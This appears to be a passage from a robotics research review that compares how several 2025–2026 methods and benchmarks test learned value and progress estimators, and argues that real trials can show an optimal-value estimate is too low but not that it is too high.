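*DREAMSTEER* (2026) uses VLAC, an existing model that estimates the progress between two images. A world model predicts the images that would follow from several candidate action sequences, VLAC scores each sequence, and the robot carries out the best one. The scores rank only the candidates, so they give no information about better actions outside that set.

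*ViVa* (2026) turns a video generator into a value function and uses it in RECAP, a training method that estimates advantages, or how much better an action does than a policy's average. Value functions used this way usually describe the policy or policies that collected the data, not the optimal one. Training with ViVa's values consistently improved performance on real robots, which shows that the values are useful for training but not that they equal the optimal value function, V∗.

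*SRPO* (2025) tests its progress score more directly, on five real-robot tasks with 30 successful and 20 failed runs each. The score correlated almost perfectly with the order of the steps and also separated successes from failures. The separation matters because a score that only tracked elapsed time would match the order of the steps equally well. *PF-RL* (2026), whose values measure progress toward a given goal, checks for the same problem by plotting values during runs with temporary failures. The value levels off or falls when a grasp fails or an object slips, and rises again once the robot makes progress. The paper's examples of successful runs include four real-world tasks.

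*RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark of 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, compares models' judgments with annotated runs. It found that a model can track forward progress and remember earlier steps well but still respond poorly when the robot undoes part of its work. Such a model may do well on successful runs but would be unreliable for finding the error region, because policies often lose value at setbacks.

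None of these tests compares a score with V∗_real. Real trials could show that an estimate of V∗_real is too low, but they couldn't establish that it is too high. Suppose a model estimates that the optimal value at the foot of the ramp is 8. A policy that reliably earns 9 from there would prove the estimate too low. If every policy the team tries earns 7 or less, the estimate may be too high, or the team may not have found the best policy yet.
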